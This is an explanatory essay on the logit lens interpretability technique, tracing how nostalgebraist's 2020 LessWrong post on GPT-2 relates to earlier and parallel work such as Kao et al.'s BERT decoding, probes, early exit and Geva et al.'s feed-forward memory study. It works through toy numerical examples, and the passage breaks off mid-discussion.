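# Who Gets Credit for the Logit Lens: A 2020 LessWrong Post and the Papers That Followed

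## What is the logit lens, and what did the 2020 post claim?

The logit lens is a technique for reading the middle layers of a language model. A model such as GPT-2 passes text through a stack of layers and turns only the last layer's output into a prediction of the next word. The logit lens applies that same final step to the output of an earlier layer, giving a prediction as if the model had stopped there. Repeating this at every layer gives a series of predictions, which researchers read as a trace of how the model reached its answer. The calculation takes a few lines of code and no training. It is now a common tool in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

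The name "logit lens" comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist. LessWrong is a public web forum about reasoning and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Its smaller sister site, the Alignment Forum, is for technical research on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, and posts there also appear on LessWrong.

Neither site is a peer-reviewed journal, but academic authors have still had to decide whether and how to credit the post. That decision is difficult because a January 2020 paper had already reported a very similar operation on another model, BERT, and a separate group of academics arrived at the same calculation within months of the post without citing it. How much their work shares with nostalgebraist's depends on details of the technique that are easy to confuse.

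### From tokens to a prediction

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. For example, the software can split "autoregressive" into "aut" and "oregressive". GPT-2's list has 50,257 entries.

The model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. In the largest version of GPT-2, each vector has 1,600 numbers. The vector then passes through the layers in turn, and the hidden state is the vector at a given token position after a given layer. Each layer has an attention sub-block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward sub-block (often called an "MLP", for multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately.

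The logit lens is possible because each layer computes a vector and adds it to the hidden state it receives, rather than replacing that state. The hidden state is therefore the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far, which researchers call the residual stream. A later LessWrong post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, uses this fact to explain the lens, saying that an early layer's state is in the same space as the final one. This is true in the sense that both vectors have 1,600 numbers and the later one includes the earlier one as a term in its sum. But it does not guarantee that a given direction in the space means the same thing after layer 12 as after layer 47, and reading layer 12 requires the meanings to be at least close.

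After the last layer, the model takes three more steps. First, LayerNorm (layer normalisation) subtracts the vector's average from each of its numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each number by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which has one column of 1,600 numbers for every item in the vocabulary. This gives 50,257 scores, called logits. Finally, softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are all positive and add up to one.

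GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and, transposed, to turn vectors back into token scores. A commenter under the post, oekenta, doubted this after reading the Hugging Face version of the code, where the two matrices have separate names. nostalgebraist pointed to OpenAI's own code, which defines the matrix once and uses it again at the end. Because the matrix is shared, the first and last vectors in the stack can be read in the same vocabulary.

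GPT-2's developers trained it to predict the next token at each position. The vector that starts out representing token *i* therefore has to change into one representing a prediction of token *i*+1 somewhere between the first layer and the last.

### The formula and a three-word example

Write *h* for the hidden state after some middle layer and *W_U* for the unembedding matrix. The logit lens is then

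softmax(LayerNorm(*h*) *W_U*)

where LayerNorm is the model's own final normalisation. If *h* is the last layer's hidden state, this is simply the model's normal output. The only change is to put in an *h* from earlier on.

A small example can be worked by hand. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and a hidden state has two numbers. The unembedding vectors are (2, 0) for "cat", (0, 2) for "dog" and (1, 1) for "sat". The example leaves out LayerNorm for now because, with only two numbers, it would turn almost every state into either (1, −1) or (−1, 1), removing most of the differences between states. A token's score is calculated by multiplying each number in the hidden state by the matching number in the token's vector and adding the results.

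If the state at a middle layer is (0.5, 1), "cat" scores 1, "dog" scores 2 and "sat" scores 1.5. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 0.19, 0.51 and 0.31, so the model's best guess at this layer is "dog". If the remaining layers then add (1.5, −0.5), the final state is (2, 0.5), the scores become 4, 1 and 2.5, and the probabilities become about 0.79, 0.04 and 0.18. The best guess is now "cat", and the lens has recovered an intermediate guess, "dog", that never appears in the model's output.

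Real models give longer sequences of the same kind. In a 2026 course at Northeastern University, the Bau Lab teaches the lens with the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". The top guesses decoded at successive depths are "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" again, and finally "trumpet".

People use the name "logit lens" for slightly different computations. The formula in the Bau Lab's course multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding matrix with no normalisation. nostalgebraist's 2020 plots used vectors after normalisation but before the learned gain and offset, according to a note "for transformer experts" in the post. In the toy case, doubling the middle state to (1, 2) leaves "dog" on top but raises its probability from 0.51 to 0.67, so dropping the normalisation mainly changes how confident a layer's prediction looks. The learned gain can also change which token comes first, because it stretches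 some directions more than others. These differences are too small to make the variants separate inventions, but a claim to have used "the identical formula" needs checking.

The usual alternative is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to test what information they hold. A Bau Lab teaching chapter on the logit lens criticizes probes because each one needs labels fixed in advance, such as parts of speech or sentiment, and because a successful probe may show what someone can extract from a hidden state without showing what the model does with it. The logit lens needs no labels or training. It applies the model's existing decoder to a hidden state, so it can describe that state only in terms of tokens from the model's vocabulary.

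### What nostalgebraist did with GPT-2

nostalgebraist published the post on 31 August 2020, at 2:47 UTC. Its subject is the largest GPT-2, with 1,558 million parameters and 48 layers, which the plots number from 0 to 47. The main test text is a stretch of the abstract of OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. This was a neat choice, since the abstract came out after GPT-2 and the model cannot have memorised it.

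The first plots are grids. Tokens run along the bottom, layers run upwards, and each cell shows the lens's top guess at that layer and position. Colour shows the size of that guess's logit, and an outline marks the cells whose guess matches the final one. Two plots cover ten tokens each and omit every other layer to save room. Many of the early guesses are wrong but plausible. After "GPT-3, an" the lens finds "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut" it finds "oreceptor", which later layers change to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175" it finds "million", but the final layers predict a comma instead of the correct "billion". The lens shows how the model reaches its own output, which may be wrong.

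Nostalgebraist inferred a rough sequence from such grids. Very early layers sometimes decode to nonsense. Later layers produce shallow guesses, meaning words of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses. Some of these phases are sometimes missing.

The top guess alone leaves out the other 50,256 scores, so the post adds two measures. One is the rank of the model's final top guess at each earlier layer. In the toy case, "cat" ranks third of three at the middle layer and first at the end. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the final top guess usually ranked near the top by the middle layers, even where it was not yet first.

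The other measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares whole distributions. It multiplies each token's final probability by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the token's probability at the layer in question, then adds up the results over all tokens. Identical distributions give zero, and the toy case gives about 0.93. In GPT-2, the divergence falls fairly smoothly from layer to layer, except for an abrupt drop between the input vectors and the output of the first layer.

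That drop puzzled nostalgebraist most. In the plots, almost nothing after the first layer looked like the input, though one would expect early hidden states to resemble the input tokens they start out as, and late ones to resemble the output. More speculatively, the post suggests that GPT-2 mostly works in "predictive space", immediately converting each token into a guess about the next one and using the remaining layers to refine that guess. nostalgebraist compared this to the view behind Universal Transformers, an earlier design that treats a transformer as refining a guess over repeated steps, but noted that GPT differs in having a fixed number of layers in which to turn token *i* into token *i*+1, so each layer used to keep the input recognisable leaves one fewer for the prediction.

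Two smaller experiments examine this further. The first uses a short text whose opening sentence says that when people say "plasma", they sometimes mean a state of matter. The next sentence starts with "Other times" and repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". After the second "when people say", the repetition makes "plasma" easy to predict. GPT-2 predicts it correctly, but the lens shows the word emerging only in the very last layers. So the model had kept the word in a form it could copy from, but one that the lens did not reveal in most layers. In the second experiment, a text repeats itself word for word, and the repetition shows up only in the upper half of the network, even after several rounds.

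The plasma case is a surprising result about GPT-2, as nostalgebraist presented it. It is also evidence that the logit lens can miss, for dozens of layers, information the model plainly has and uses. nostalgebraist acknowledged that the method is partial, calling it a "lens" because it is one way of extracting information among others, and writing that it shows "some of what is going on, not all of it".

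The post's examples are individual passages: twenty tokens of an abstract, the plasma sentences, a looping text, and whatever else a reader chose to run in the accompanying notebook. The post doesn't average over a dataset, so it can't show how often the final guess is already the top guess by, say, layer 30. A few passages are enough to show that the middle layers of GPT-2 decode into something sensible, because vectors in an unrelated basis would have given junk throughout. But they are weak evidence for the general statements in the post's overview, such as that the distributions "often" come close to the final one long before the last layer.

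The post's first sentence introduces an observation "which I have not seen made elsewhere". This modest claim covers only what nostalgebraist had read. It is not a claim of priority over the literature, and the post does not describe a search for earlier work. nostalgebraist did mention that other research on transformer internals had mostly examined attention, which shows which positions the model draws on, while the logit lens shows what the model has arrived at after each step.

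### Why the trick can work

nostalgebraist also asked why middle layers should be readable at all, and the answer is among the better parts of the post. One can imagine a model that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes and on which the lens fails. Let each layer rotate the hidden state by some arbitrary amount before doing anything else, and let the next layer take the rotation into account. No information goes missing and the output is the same, but the unembedding matrix no longer fits the states in between.

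In the toy case, rotating the middle state (0.5, 1) clockwise by a quarter-circle gives (1, −0.5). The scores become 2, −1 and 0.5, and the lens now gives "cat" with a probability of 0.79 instead of "dog". If a later layer undid the rotation, the model's output would stay the same despite the different lens reading.

GPT-2 evidently does not do this, and nostalgebraist gave two reasons. The first is the residual connections. Each layer outputs its input plus a learned addition, so leaving the vector as it is costs nothing, while rotating it would take deliberate work. That tends to keep the layers in a common basis. (When a later commenter asked why "dog" should go with the same dimensions in layer after layer, the whole of the reply was that the model has residual connections.)

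The other reason is weight decay, a penalty that developers commonly apply in training and that grows with the sum of the squares of the model's weights. This penalty is smaller for many small changes than for one big one. If a single layer makes a change of size 4, the penalty is 16, but if four layers each make a change of size 1, the total penalty is 4. Training therefore favours models that move from input to output a little at a time, which would explain why the guesses shift smoothly.

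nostalgebraist offered this as a good story and ran no experiment that could test it, such as training a model without weight decay. The story also explains too much. If the changes are small and the basis is shared, the early layers ought to look like the input, and the post had just reported that they do not. nostalgebraist saw the conflict and said so, allowing for "some math fact I'm missing here". One possible way out was that the input survives in disguise, with "plasma" stored as "the kind of word that follows *plasma*". The author was not persuaded, partly because each layer would have to learn the conversion separately, and partly because the earliest readings ought then to look like naive guesses at the next word. Often they do. Just as often they are oddities like "Garland".

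### What the commenters changed

In the comments, a reader called Gurkenglas partly undercut the puzzle of the vanishing input by pointing out that KL divergence is not a distance. It is not symmetric and does not obey the triangle inequality, so a layer can be close to both the output and the input by this measure. In the toy case, comparing the final distribution with the middle one gives 0.93, and comparing them the other way round gives 1.20. To say that the hidden state "jumps" away from the input and then travels smoothly to the output is to assume that KL divergences are lengths along a path. Gurkenglas and another reader, algon33, suggested measuring every layer against the input instead.

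nostalgebraist ran the plots and added a long addendum, crediting both by name. There is still a fast change after the first layer, but it is far smaller than the one in the original plots. There is an arithmetical reason to expect something like this. Put an input vector straight through the unembedding matrix and nearly all the probability goes to the input token itself, which leaves next to nothing for the tokens that the model finally favours; comparing the final distribution with that one is bound to produce an enormous number. (In the toy vocabulary, the vector for "dog" decodes to "dog" with a probability of 0.87.) Aryaman Arora, in a later LessWrong comment, reported that for GPT-2 this round trip works almost perfectly, with the token that goes in coming out on top.

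The addendum also tracks the input token's rank at later layers. In many cases the rank falls to the hundreds or thousands and stays there, which is still fairly high in a vocabulary of about 50,000. The pattern varies with context, and the ranks of three commas in the same passage change quite differently across layers. The first "plasma" in the plasma text keeps a strikingly high rank. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers keep rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them, but noted a counterexample in the same set of plots. "G" and "PT" rank lower than the guess would predict, even though "GPT" is appearing for the first time.

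So the published claim became weaker and better supported. But the overview at the top of the post still has the original claim, that the model converts its inputs "immediately" into something very different. The correction comes near the end, so someone who cites the post after reading only the overview could miss it.

Other commenters offered some of the feedback that referees give on a paper. gwern supplied related layer visualisations, "Looking for Grammar in All The Right Places". evhub proposed training linear models to reconstruct the input from the hidden states, either one for all layers or one per layer, which might show whether the input is preserved in parts of the space that the output hardly uses. nostalgebraist called it a great idea. Another commenter argued that the jump at the first layer was to be expected, because an input vector can at best encode a prediction from one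 word, and the model first brings in context at that layer. Another cited published experiments which found that masked language models, which fill in blanks, partly lose information about a token's identity and recover it near the top layers, while GPT-style models do not. The plasma example seemed to show GPT-2 doing this too, and the commenter wrote that if this was not already known, "I think there's a paper in here."

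### The notebook of May 2021

On 17 May 2021, nearly nine months after publication, nostalgebraist added a note at the top of the post linking to a new notebook, a page of runnable code on Google's free Colab service. The notebook extends the work in three directions.

The notebook tries the lens on models from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including Salesforce's CTRL and the GPT-Neo family, which the volunteer group EleutherAI built as an open counterpart to GPT-3. According to Arora, it shows that the lens works decently on GPT-2 at various sizes but is close to useless on GPT-Neo, where every layer before the last decodes to wildly unlikely tokens, though the larger versions do somewhat better. So the shared basis that makes GPT-2 readable is specific to GPT-2 and models like it. Residual connections alone do not guarantee it, since GPT-Neo has them too.

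A second extension changes the decoder, which nostalgebraist said "dramatically helps with interpreting some models". Another participant in Arora's discussion said the changed decoder includes the model's final block, so the middle-layer state skips the layers in between but still passes through the last one before the unembedding. If that description is right, the method still needs no training, but it no longer just reads a hidden state with the output matrix. The state first goes through a full layer of attention and feed-forward computation, which may produce some of what appears in the result.

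The notebook also looks separately at the contributions of the attention and feed-forward sub-blocks. Since a layer adds its output to the residual stream, one can decode the addition by itself. In the toy case, the later layers added (1.5, −0.5). Multiplied by the token vectors, this gives 3 for "cat", −1 for "dog" and 1 for "sat", which is the change in the scores between the middle state and the final one. The addition alone therefore shows that these layers raised the score for "cat" and lowered it for "dog". (In a real model, LayerNorm means the sum is no longer exact, but the idea still applies.) This belongs to a wider family of methods called vocabulary projection, in which researchers multiply any internal vector by the unembedding matrix to read it as tokens. The vector can be an activation, which changes with the input, or a weight, which stays fixed after training. *LogitLens4LLMs*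 (2025) is a toolkit that records attention and feed-forward outputs for the same kind of analysis in two much more recent model families, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1.

Code also helped spread the method. The Python package *transformer-utils*, available on PyPI, has a function that draws logit-lens plots. It can also load a 2.7-billion-parameter model in a free Colab session with about 12 GB of memory. For background, its description refers users to nostalgebraist's post and an article by Jay Alammar on visualising hidden states.

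The notebook's date matters for credit because forum posts can be revised. This one now contains text from August 2020, an addendum that came out of the comments, and a pointer to work from May 2021, all at one address. A citation to "nostalgebraist, 2020" could refer to any of these, although the analysis of sub-blocks dates from 2021.

### What there is to credit

Who was first with a result depends on how one describes the result. The teaching chapter from the Bau Lab introduces the post as the first attempt to interpret the internal workings of a GPT-like model. That may well be true if it refers to decoding GPT's hidden states into tokens, but it can hardly be literally true, since nostalgebraist referred to existing work on attention. Much of the disagreement over the logit lens comes from such differences in description, so it helps to separate five things that a citation might be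 for.

- Decoding a middle layer with the model's own output head, meaning the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, and training nothing. This is the bare operation. It makes no difference here what kind of transformer one uses or what one wants the result for, so the earliest person to do it on any model has the broadest claim.

- Doing it in a model that predicts the next token. A model like BERT fills in blanks, and its output at a position concerns the token at that same position. GPT-2's output concerns the token after. The lens therefore shows the vector for one word turning into a guess about another, and nostalgebraist's puzzle over what becomes of the input takes its shape from that. Someone could regard this as a new finding or as the old operation carried over to a new model, and I doubt that the mathematics settles which.

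- Reading the decoded layers as a prediction that develops. There are other reasons to decode a middle layer. In early exit, engineers produce the output from a middle layer to save computation, and they care whether the answer is good enough to stop at, hardly at all about how it came to be. Most of nostalgebraist's post is interpretation of the layer-by-layer sequence, and for the general picture of a guess under refinement the author pointed to Universal Transformers.

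- Measuring the effect over a dataset. The post of 2020 does not do this. It has suitable measures, rank and KL divergence, and applies them to single passages, which leaves open how typical those passages are and how far the lens can mislead.

- Naming it. The phrase "logit lens" is nostalgebraist's. Coining a name is a separate act from doing the calculation, and an author who writes "the logit lens" with a reference to the post could be crediting either one.

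## Had anyone decoded middle layers this way before the post?

Someone probably had, though the dates leave some doubt. In *Further Boosting BERT-based Models by Duplicating Existing Layers*, Kao et al. (2020), from National Taiwan University, studied what happens to BERT when one removes its layers or runs them twice. In a later version of the paper, they fed every hidden layer of BERT to BERT's own output layer, without training anything, and looked at which words came out. The first version appeared seven months before nostalgebraist's post, and a reader of the post has since asked people to cite both the paper and the post.

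Older research on probes, residual networks and early exit also had parts of the idea, and some of it came very close to the logit lens.

### Reading BERT with its own output layer

BERT's developers at Google trained it to fill in blanks by picking 15% of the tokens in ordinary text and replacing most of them with a mask marker. The model had to predict the original token at each picked position, using the words on both sides. The developers left a tenth of the picked tokens unchanged, so the model also learned to reproduce words it could see.

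Kao's group took complete, unmasked sentences from three standard datasets, SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), SNLI (pairs of sentences that may or may not contradict each other) and SQuAD 2.0 (questions about Wikipedia passages). They collected the hidden states after every layer and passed each one to the pretrained output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. Their measure, token accuracy, is the share of positions at which the top-scoring token matches the input token. If the input is "dog sat cat" and a layer decodes to "dog sat dog", token accuracy at that layer is two thirds.

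In most of the models Kao's group tried, the intermediate layers scored above 80%. The models included several versions of BERT and of ALBERT, a variant that uses one set of weights for all its layers. The group found the result surprising because the output layer had received only the final hidden state during pretraining.

The group treated BERT-large as an outlier because its layers behaved so differently from those of the other models. Size alone can't be the reason, since the largest ALBERT model, xxlarge, followed roughly the same pattern as BERT-base. The failure resembles the one nostalgebraist later found in GPT-Neo, and residual connections did not prevent it in either model.

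The rest of the paper is about a practical trick. If a layer's output is already in a form that the end of the model can use, then perhaps the model can tolerate running some layers twice. Kao's group inserted copies of existing layers into a pretrained model and then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a particular task. The copying itself required no training. To get from *N* layers to *K*, they copied the first *K* − *N* layers and put each copy next to its original, so a 12-layer model stretched to 15 runs layers 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and so on up to 12. Copying the last layers instead brought no benefit, and copying one layer several times made the model worse. (In ALBERT the choice of layer makes no difference, because all of them have the same weights.)

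Scores rose on SQuAD and SNLI but hardly moved on SST-2. Kao's group thought this was because SST-2 was easy enough that the original models already did well, though their conclusion still lists it among the tasks the method improves. For BERT-large, no version with copied layers beat the original, which the group linked to the odd behaviour of the model's hidden layers. That explanation is sensible, but it rests on one model, and a difference in how the models respond to fine-tuning could explain the same result.

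### Which version contains the decoding?

The first version of the paper dates from 25 January 2020. In its abstract, Kao et al. reported as their main finding that removing or duplicating most layers in BERT "would not change their outputs", and they did not mention feeding hidden layers to the output layer. By February 2021 they had changed the title to *BERT's Output Layer Recognizes All Hidden Layers?* and rewritten the abstract. They now listed the reconstruction of the input sentence first among their findings and presented layer duplication as an application of the new main finding.

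arXiv, the server where the group posted the paper, keeps all versions at one address and under the date of the first. Someone who cites "Kao et al., 2020" for decoding hidden layers is therefore combining the January date with a claim that the group put forward prominently only later. If the decoding experiment was already in the January text, it came before the post. If the group added it for the revision of February 2021, the post came first by more than five months.

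The January abstract gives some support to the earlier date, because removing layers can amount to the same thing as the logit lens. Removing layers 9 to 12 from a 12-layer model sends the hidden state from layer 8 straight to the output layer, which gives exactly the same result as applying the lens at layer 8. Removing only layer 5 is different, because the later layers still run and may compensate for the missing one. The phrase "removing or duplicating most layers" could mean removing most of the layers at once, or removing one layer at a time and finding that most of them are dispensable.

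The revised paper's reference list also stops at 2019, which suggests that the group wrote most of the text around the time of the first version and changed the emphasis afterwards. They could still have added a new experiment later, since authors often add results without updating their references. The decoding probably does go back to January 2020, but a firm claim of priority would require finding it in the text of that first version.

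Kao's group did not cite nostalgebraist's post, and nostalgebraist did not cite their paper. Neither omission proves ignorance, but the two works approached the problem so differently that independent discovery is the natural explanation. Kao's group cited research on making networks shallower, including a method by Angela Fan and colleagues (2019) that randomly drops layers during training so that users can remove some of them later. They also cited *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), in which Gino Brunner and colleagues trained maps to recover input tokens from hidden states. A reader of those two papers could easily wonder whether BERT's own output layer would recover the tokens by itself.

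### Recovering the input and predicting the next word

The calculation differs slightly between the two models. BERT's output layer applies one extra learned transformation before the normalisation and unembedding that GPT-2 also has. BERT also normalises the hidden state after each addition inside every layer, whereas GPT-2 normalises the running sum only at the end. A middle state in BERT is therefore not the plain sum that makes the lens easy to explain for GPT-2, so it is more surprising that BERT's output layer can decode it. Kao's decoding is still the same kind of operation, because in both cases a researcher applies the model's existing output layers to a middle state without training anything.

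When the input to BERT is a complete sentence, the correct output at each position is the word already there, so the starting vector and the final output stand for the same token. If layer 6 decodes to "dog", the model may have predicted the word from its context, or the residual connections may have carried it up from the input. Token accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations, even when it is above 80%.

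The puzzle of the vanishing input arises because GPT-2's input and output are usually different words. It could not have appeared in Kao's experiment, which ran BERT on unmasked sentences, where the input and the expected output are the same. Masking a word and finding the first layer from which BERT's output layer can restore it could separate prediction from reconstruction of the input. Kao's group interpreted their result only as reconstruction, and their design supports no more than that.

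The paper by Kao's group gives better evidence of how reliably the trick works. They measured accuracy over whole datasets and compared many models, which is how they found that BERT-large was an exception. nostalgebraist's 2020 post covers only a handful of passages and one model, but its grids are better for seeing how a prediction takes shape.

Commenters on the post came close to making this comparison, but none named the paper. Riccardo Volpato cited experiments in which masked models partly lost a token's identity and then recovered it. Kao's accuracy figures show that this loss was limited, since in most of the models the output layer could still identify more than four out of five tokens at the intermediate layers. A partial loss is consistent with those figures, because a token's score can fall relative to other tokens' scores and still be the highest.

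### The comment that asks for a second citation

Much later, a commenter on *interpreting GPT* found the paper and wrote that it "invents essentially the same technique as the logit lens". The commenter added that the paper came out a few months before the post and that people who cite the post should consider citing the paper too. The comment is very unlikely to date from the post's first months, since the commenter used the revised title and guessed that nostalgebraist's post was the most cited LessWrong post in academic work.

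The comment appears to have drawn no reply, and the notes nostalgebraist added at the top of the post do not mention Kao's paper. Readers who open the post to learn where the technique comes from will therefore see the claim of novelty in the first sentence, but they may not reach the correction, which is far down in the comments.

The commenter was right that the calculations are "essentially" the same, despite the extra transformation in BERT's output layer. The task changed from restoring a visible word to predicting the next one, so whether the technique is the same depends on whether "technique" means a calculation or a way of studying models. The request to cite both works is reasonable because even someone who regards the GPT-2 result as new would want to know about the BERT result. The commenter did not address the paper's change of title and abstract. The paper preceded the post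 by a few months, but the decoding only probably did.

### Trained probes, from 2016

Researchers had been decoding middle layers with trained classifiers for years. In *Understanding Intermediate Layers Using Linear Classifier Probes* (2016), Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained a separate linear classifier on the output of each layer of image-recognition networks, leaving the networks unchanged. They found that classifiers trained on deeper layers classified images more accurately. Their results show an answer becoming available layer by layer, with the same overall shape as many of nostalgebraist's plots.

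The difference is in the matrix. For the hidden state *h* at layer *k*, a probe computes

softmax(*h* *W_k*)

where the researcher has to learn a new *W_k* for each layer. The logit lens uses the model's own *W_U* throughout. Applied to GPT-2's full vocabulary, a probe would need 1,600 × 50,257 weights, or about 80 million, at every layer. For 48 layers that comes to 3.9 billion, more than twice as many as in GPT-2 itself.

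Training a probe also changes what its success shows. If the hidden states at some layer are rotated, as in nostalgebraist's thought experiment, a probe trained on the rotated states will do just as well as before because it learns the rotated directions, but the lens will fail. A successful probe therefore shows only that the layer contains the information in some accessible form. A good lens reading also shows that this form is roughly the one the output layer uses. So Alain and Bengio's results could not have shown that GPT-2's middle layers would be readable without training a probe.

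### Residual networks as repeated refinement

There was, however, a theoretical reason to expect it. Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues, in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017), asked what residual connections do to the way an image classifier reaches its answer. Write *L* for the loss, the number that training tries to make small, and suppose a layer receives *h* and adds *F*. For a small addition,

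*L*(*h* + *F*) ≈ *L*(*h*) + *F* · ∇*L*(*h*)

Here ∇*L*(*h*) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The loss falls when *F* points away from the gradient. Repeating this step for each later layer shows that the final loss is roughly the loss at a middle state plus those layers' contributions. Training lowers the total, so it tends to make each layer move the state in a direction that improves the answer.

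The toy vocabulary illustrates this. At the middle state (0.5, 1), "cat" has a probability of 0.19. If "cat" is the right answer and the loss is the negative logarithm of its probability, the loss is 1.68, and it falls fastest in the direction (1.32, −1.32). The later layers add (1.5, −0.5), which points largely the same way. The formula predicts that the loss will fall by 1.5 × 1.32 + 0.5 × 1.32, or 2.64, but it actually falls by 1.44, to 0.24. The prediction is too high because the approximation is accurate only for small additions, and this one is large.

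Computing *L*(*h*) for a middle state means passing that state straight to the network's final classifier and skipping the later layers, so the formula already assumes that a model's own output head can be applied to its middle layers. In an image network this works only across layers whose outputs have the same dimensions, and Jastrzębski's group wanted to know whether each layer lowers the loss, not which category it favours. Still, if credit belongs to whoever first did this on any kind of network, then work on images from 2017 is a serious rival to both Kao's paper and the post.

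In their experiments, early layers tended to change the representation substantially and later ones to refine it. This is close to what nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2, where an abrupt first step was followed by a smooth approach to the output. nostalgebraist did not cite the paper and explained the smoothness by weight decay instead. The argument from the loss doesn't need weight decay, but it doesn't guarantee readable words, since a state can move steadily towards a better answer while its top-scoring token remains nonsense, as in GPT-Neo.

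nostalgebraist did cite one version of this idea, the Universal Transformer, which Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues introduced in 2018. An ordinary transformer has different weights in each layer. A Universal Transformer applies one layer repeatedly, and it can stop sooner at some positions than at others. Because every step applies the same function, it is natural to see each step as a revision of the same guess. ALBERT shares its weights across layers in much the same way, which makes Kao's result on ALBERT less surprising than the one on BERT, because ALBERT's layer has to be able to process its own output. For GPT-2, whose 48 layers all have their own weights, the comparison was only an analogy. nostalgebraist also pointed out that a Universal Transformer has an encoder for the input and a separate decoder for the output, while GPT-2 has only a decoder. Dehghani's group offered a view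 of what depth is for, but they were proposing a new model rather than a way to decode the middle layers of an existing one.

### Models built to stop early

Engineers working on early exit had the most practical reason to decode a middle layer. In *Depth-Adaptive Transformer* (2019), Maha Elbayad and colleagues applied early exit to models that generate text, such as translation systems. They trained the model to predict the next word from several different layers, then compared ways of choosing which layer to use. The most effective method was a small classifier that decides after each layer whether to stop, and learns from whether that layer's prediction is correct.

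With this method, the group cut the number of decoder layers by more than three quarters without losing accuracy compared with a well-tuned ordinary transformer. Others had tried early exit before them. Their references include the Universal Transformer and BranchyNet, an earlier system for exiting a neural network before the end.

Elbayad's group had a transformer producing next-word predictions from its middle layers a year before nostalgebraist's post. The calculation looks much the same as the logit lens, but Elbayad's group had trained the middle layers to make these predictions. Their success shows that a model can learn to give good answers early, but it leaves open whether a model without this training would produce sensible predictions before its last layer. Kao's group and nostalgebraist both tested models trained only at the final output, so they discovered that middle layers could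 be readable without anyone having trained them to be.

An engineer who wants early exit has to train or retrain the model, whereas anyone with a model's weights can try the logit lens on it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) classes the lens as an early-exit technique but separates it from the others because they require changes to training, so researchers can't use them to analyse an existing model.

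## Did academic work on vocabulary-space projections reach the idea independently?

Academic work on vocabulary-space projections probably reached the idea independently, although none of the people involved seems to have said so in public. Four months after nostalgebraist's post, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) published *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* to explain what the feed-forward sub-blocks of a language model do. Late in the paper, they decoded the residual stream at every layer with the model's own output matrix, which is the logit lens, but they did not use that name or cite the post. In 2022, Geva and three new co-authors built a second paper on the same operation and cited the first paper for it.

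nostalgebraist had started from hidden states. Geva's group started from the model's weights and came to hidden states only when they asked how the separate parts combine into a prediction. This route is the best evidence that they found the operation for themselves.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

Geva's group began with a complaint that nostalgebraist had also made, that most research on transformers looked at attention. Feed-forward sub-blocks hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, and researchers knew little about what they do. Leaving out some constants, a feed-forward sub-block computes

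FF(*x*) = *f*(*x* *K*ᵀ) *V*

where *x* is the incoming vector, *K* and *V* are learned matrices, and *f* is a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each row of *K* is a key, and the matching row of *V* is its value vector. The sub-block multiplies *x* by every key to see how well they match, sets the negative results to zero, and then adds up the value vectors in proportion to the results. Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues had pointed out in 2019 that this closely resembles a "neural memory", in which a network looks up stored vectors by their keys. Geva's group wanted to know what the memories contain.

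In the three-word example, the middle state is (0.5, 1). A memory with the key (1, 0) and the value vector (3, −1) would match that state with a strength of 0.5, so it would add half of its value vector, (1.5, −0.5), which is what the later layers added. A memory with the key (1, −1) would get a match of −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero, so it would add nothing.

The group studied a model that Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli had trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model has 16 layers with 4,096 memories each. For ten randomly chosen keys per layer, the group found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that best matched each key. They then asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns that at least three of the 25 shared.

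The students found at least one pattern for all 160 keys, and 3.6 on average. A key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows. Patterns in layers 1 to 9 were mostly shallow, such as a shared last word, while patterns in layers 10 to 16 had more to do with topic. Three out of 25 is a low threshold, and the group reported no comparison with randomly chosen sentences, so it is hard to know how many patterns the students would have found anyway. In a second test, which did not depend on anyone's judgement, the group deleted the last word from the best-matching texts of 1,600 keys. This weakened the match less in the upper layers than in the lower ones, as one would expect if the upper keys respond to topic.

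### Reading a value vector as tokens

The group then asked whether a memory's value vector predicts the word that comes after the text its key detects. To turn a value vector *v* into a distribution over tokens, they computed

softmax(*v* *E*)

where *E* is their symbol for the unembedding matrix. This is vocabulary projection applied to a weight, which nostalgebraist's 2020 post does not attempt.

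In the toy case, the value vector (3, −1) gives scores of 6 for "cat", −2 for "dog" and 2 for "sat", and "cat" gets a probability of 0.98. But the model added only half of this vector. Halving the scores to 3, −1 and 1 lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.87 but doesn't change the order of the tokens. Geva and colleagues therefore relied on the ranking of tokens and treated the probabilities as rough.

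For each memory, they compared the value vector's top token with the word that actually followed the key's best-matching text. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10, but agreement rose quickly from layer 11 and reached 3.5%. Picking at random from the model's vocabulary of about 270,000 words would be right about 0.0004% of the time.

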